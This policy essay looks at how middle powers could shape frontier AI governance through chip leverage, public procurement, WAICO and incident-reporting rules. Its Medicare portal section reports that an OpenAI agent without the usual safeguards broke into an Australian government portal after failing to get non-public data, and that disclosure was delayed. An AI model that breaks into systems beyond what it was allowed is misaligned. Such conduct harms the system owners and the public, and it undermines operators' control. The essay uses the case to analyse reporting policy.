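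Several writers have proposed ways to give such a group more power. Most want to secure continued access to American models, which is a different goal from making American developers more careful. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*, published before the New Delhi summit, recommends that the EU and countries such as Japan, India and Britain share the cost of developing frontier AI, so that they depend less on access to foreign models. Forethought, a research group, proposes a direct trade in which middle powers supply chips and the United States guarantees them access to its best models.

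These proposals rely most on chip equipment. The Dutch company ASML and several Japanese companies make chipmaking machines, and South Korea makes the fast memory that AI chips need. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wants middle powers to build a frontier AI company together. He expects Washington to respond with tariffs, less intelligence sharing or a block on Nvidia chips. According to *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, middle powers would then have to threaten to slow or divert their own semiconductor supplies. Forethought even suggests threatening to sell chips and equipment to China instead, but admits that this is politically unlikely.

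The best evidence against this plan comes from the Netherlands. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials about the talks over ASML's sales to China between 2022 and 2024. The Dutch agreed in January 2023 to restrict sales of some machines, but China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. The United States then extended its own export controls to less advanced Dutch machines. It could do so because the machines contain American technology, and the light source for ASML's best machines comes from the company's subsidiary in San Diego.

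None of the former American officials named fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back stronger controls. They mostly wanted to preserve the alliance. Dylan concludes that a chokepoint gives a country leverage over a stronger state only if the stronger state has no easy substitute, losing the supply would hurt the stronger state more than withholding it would hurt the country, and the country can survive retaliation. The Netherlands met the first condition but probably not the other two.

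This is one case, and former officials may not want to admit that a small ally worried them. The Dutch also never threatened to cut off American buyers, so the case can't show what such a threat would achieve. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj agrees that ASML has brought the Netherlands more American pressure, but notes that no group of middle powers has yet pooled its assets. A group might meet the third condition more easily than the Netherlands could alone.

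Middle powers are much weaker in capital. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, much of it for AI. The EU's latest programme for large AI computing centres offers up to €10 billion of public money and is meant to attract another €20 billion from investors. Talent is more evenly spread, though Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* estimates that the United States and China have nearly 70% of the world's leading AI researchers. It suggests a partnership in which India supplies talent, France low-carbon computing and Japan precision hardware. If Washington restricted access to American models, the partners could threaten to switch to open ones.

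Their buying power is more promising. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea reserve part of their public spending for jointly developed AI in areas such as hospitals, railways and power grids, where buyers care who controls the system. Participants would get access to shared computing in return for money, data or orders. But Japan's most promising project, Noetra, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so Washington could still disrupt it.

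Public buyers could also require any developer that wants a government contract to report incidents promptly and accept outside tests, which would cost much less than building a new industry. A company could refuse and lose the sale, but threatening to withhold contracts would not put the buyers' own chip supply at risk.

### Can middle powers stay together?

Critics doubt that these countries agree on enough. Carnegie Endowment's *The Middle Power Moment* (2026) expects changing groups of governments to cooperate on particular projects, because their interests and values differ too much for a permanent front. It also warns that both superpowers may try to stop this cooperation. The EU had trouble agreeing even on whether to join Pax Silica, because France at first opposed it.

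In GZERO Media's *Stuck in the middle?*, Emma Ashford of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that groups of middle powers do best when they focus on narrow issues and avoid confronting a superpower directly. By that reasoning, a common rule on reporting AI incidents is more likely to succeed than a joint rival to OpenAI. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, which offers about $10 million for work on the subject, suggests that these countries could also use their skills to evaluate models independently or check whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement. Both roles would require access from developers or their governments.

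### What WAICO offers

WAICO's 29 founding members signed its agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed* lists them all. It is an unlikely source, but its list matches the regional totals in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

| Region | Founding signatories |
|---|---|
| Asia (12) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan |
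| Africa (10) | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (4) | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
| Europe (3) | Belarus, Russia, Serbia |

No G7 country or EU member signed on to WAICO, and neither did India, South Korea, Australia, Singapore or the United Arab Emirates. Its members have at most a quarter of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, and nearly all of that is probably in China. OpenAI and Anthropic have no reason to change a model at WAICO's request unless its members agree on conditions for selling in their markets.

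China presents WAICO as an answer to developing countries' demands for a share in AI. The founding agreement says the organisation will make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Members can expect a place to exchange ideas, support research and work on common standards. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the launch conference that every nation needs a seat at the table. A seat is attractive to a country such as Lesotho, which was not invited to the Bletchley summit.

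WAICO may be mainly for show. Its reported aims are so general that nobody could fail to meet them, and the launch reports mention no budget or promise of computing power. Members also don't need WAICO to get Chinese technology, because anyone can download China's open-weight models. China gains a headquarters in Shanghai and the appearance of leading the developing world even if the organisation does very little.

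That judgement may be premature, since WAICO is only a few months old. The UN's climate panel and the IAEA also began with general aims. WAICO could become useful if China used it to share computing, train regulators or promote safety tests that its own developers had to pass. American officials seem to take it seriously, since the State Department drafted a letter apparently meant to keep partners out of it.

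### A test case: the Medicare portal

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency and then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. The agent ran on an unreleased model without the usual safeguards. OpenAI later wrote that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. The company said it had found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and messages to reconstruct what happened next.

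OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of its agents' past activity. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at a public inbox for reporting security flaws. Staff first saw the message about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on 15 September. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on 19 September, after someone in the minister's office asked whether anybody had told it.

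The institute learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to tell the Australian government, and the news took nine more to reach the institute from other Australian offices. A legal duty to report promptly could have removed most of the 29-day delay. It would not have helped OpenAI notice the breach sooner, and no international forum would have made Australian officials inform their own institute faster.

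| What Australia wanted | Could it compel this? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| To close the weakness | Yes, on its own systems | Services Australia took the portal offline |
| To hear about the breach promptly | No. It had no reporting rule for AI incidents | OpenAI waited at least 29 days |
| Testimony from OpenAI's chief executive | Not while he was in the United States | Sam Altman declined and sent a deputy |
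| A penalty | Unclear. Officials were considering whether the agent's actions broke the law | No penalty by the time of the October hearing |
| Safer training methods | No | OpenAI said it had added real-time monitoring |

The deputy was Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.

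Political pressure may have made OpenAI disclose a breach quickly, which the law could not do. Shortly before the hearing, OpenAI told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. But OpenAI had just had weeks of bad publicity and wanted to keep working in Australia, and a developer with less to lose might not have reported the breach.

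### Would a forum have helped?

The International Network, which includes Australia and the United States, writes guidance on testing but has no system for warning members about incidents such as the breach. OpenAI reported the breach to a Services Australia inbox rather than to either country's AI institute. Neither the UN Panel nor the Global Dialogue can require a company to report an incident.

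The incident channel between the United States and China did not exist in June and does not include Australia. The EU's reporting rule comes closer to what Australia needed because it requires the developer to report serious incidents. But the reports go to European authorities, and the rule may not cover an unreleased model. Even if the Commission had heard first, Australia would have had to rely on its goodwill to find out.

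A domestic law would have helped Australia more than any of these forums. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027 and could make prompt incident reporting a condition of doing business there. But Australia is a much smaller market than the EU and easier for a frontier developer to leave. The signatories of the September statement could reduce that problem by agreeing on a common definition of an incident, deadline and reporting form. A developer would then have to leave many markets to avoid a modest amount of paperwork. The rule would have to cover tests and training as well as products on sale, or it would miss the next case like Medicare.

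### Would acting alone harden Washington's refusal?

Critics of these efforts can reasonably object that rules made without the United States will make it less willing to cooperate and will divide other countries into rival camps. American developers would see foreign rules as a penalty for their success, and their government might retaliate. The State Department drafted a letter, which Reuters reported in August, warning partners against joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Brookings thinks the letter's immediate target was WAICO, but points out that the wording is broad enough to cover a group of middle powers with no connection to China.

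Nobody has confirmed that the department sent the letter, but governments have other reasons to take the threat seriously. After trade talks with Canada collapsed in August, the United States put a 50% tariff on at least $20 billion of Canadian goods. Carney said one of the last American demands would have limited Canada's freedom to form new trade alliances. Canada matched the tariffs, but many countries could not do the same to protect an AI rule.

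The fear of rival blocs also has some basis, since neither superpower joined the September statement and no G7 country belongs to WAICO. But the camps overlap. Kazakhstan has signed both Pax Silica and the WAICO agreement, and Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the International Network. The EU joined Pax Silica weeks before it began enforcing the AI Act against American companies. An American demand for exclusive loyalty could divide these countries more than the rules would.

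It is harder to tell whether foreign rules make the United States more resistant, since it also rejected UN bodies with no binding power. It has also changed its position under friendly pressure, most recently in October over British access. Governments that want American cooperation should probably avoid singling out American companies and leave room for the United States to join on equal terms.

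Supporters of going ahead reply that the United States can join later only if there is something to join. Past treaties offer limited support for that hope, because the United States never joined the Kyoto Protocol or the landmine ban, though it did adopt some of the ban's restrictions. A more realistic hope is that American lawmakers will borrow from rules that American companies already follow abroad, much as California has drawn on the International AI Safety Report. If OpenAI and Anthropic spend several years reporting incidents to the European Union and Australia on the same form, Congress could require them to send copies to the US government without creating a new system or needing a treaty.
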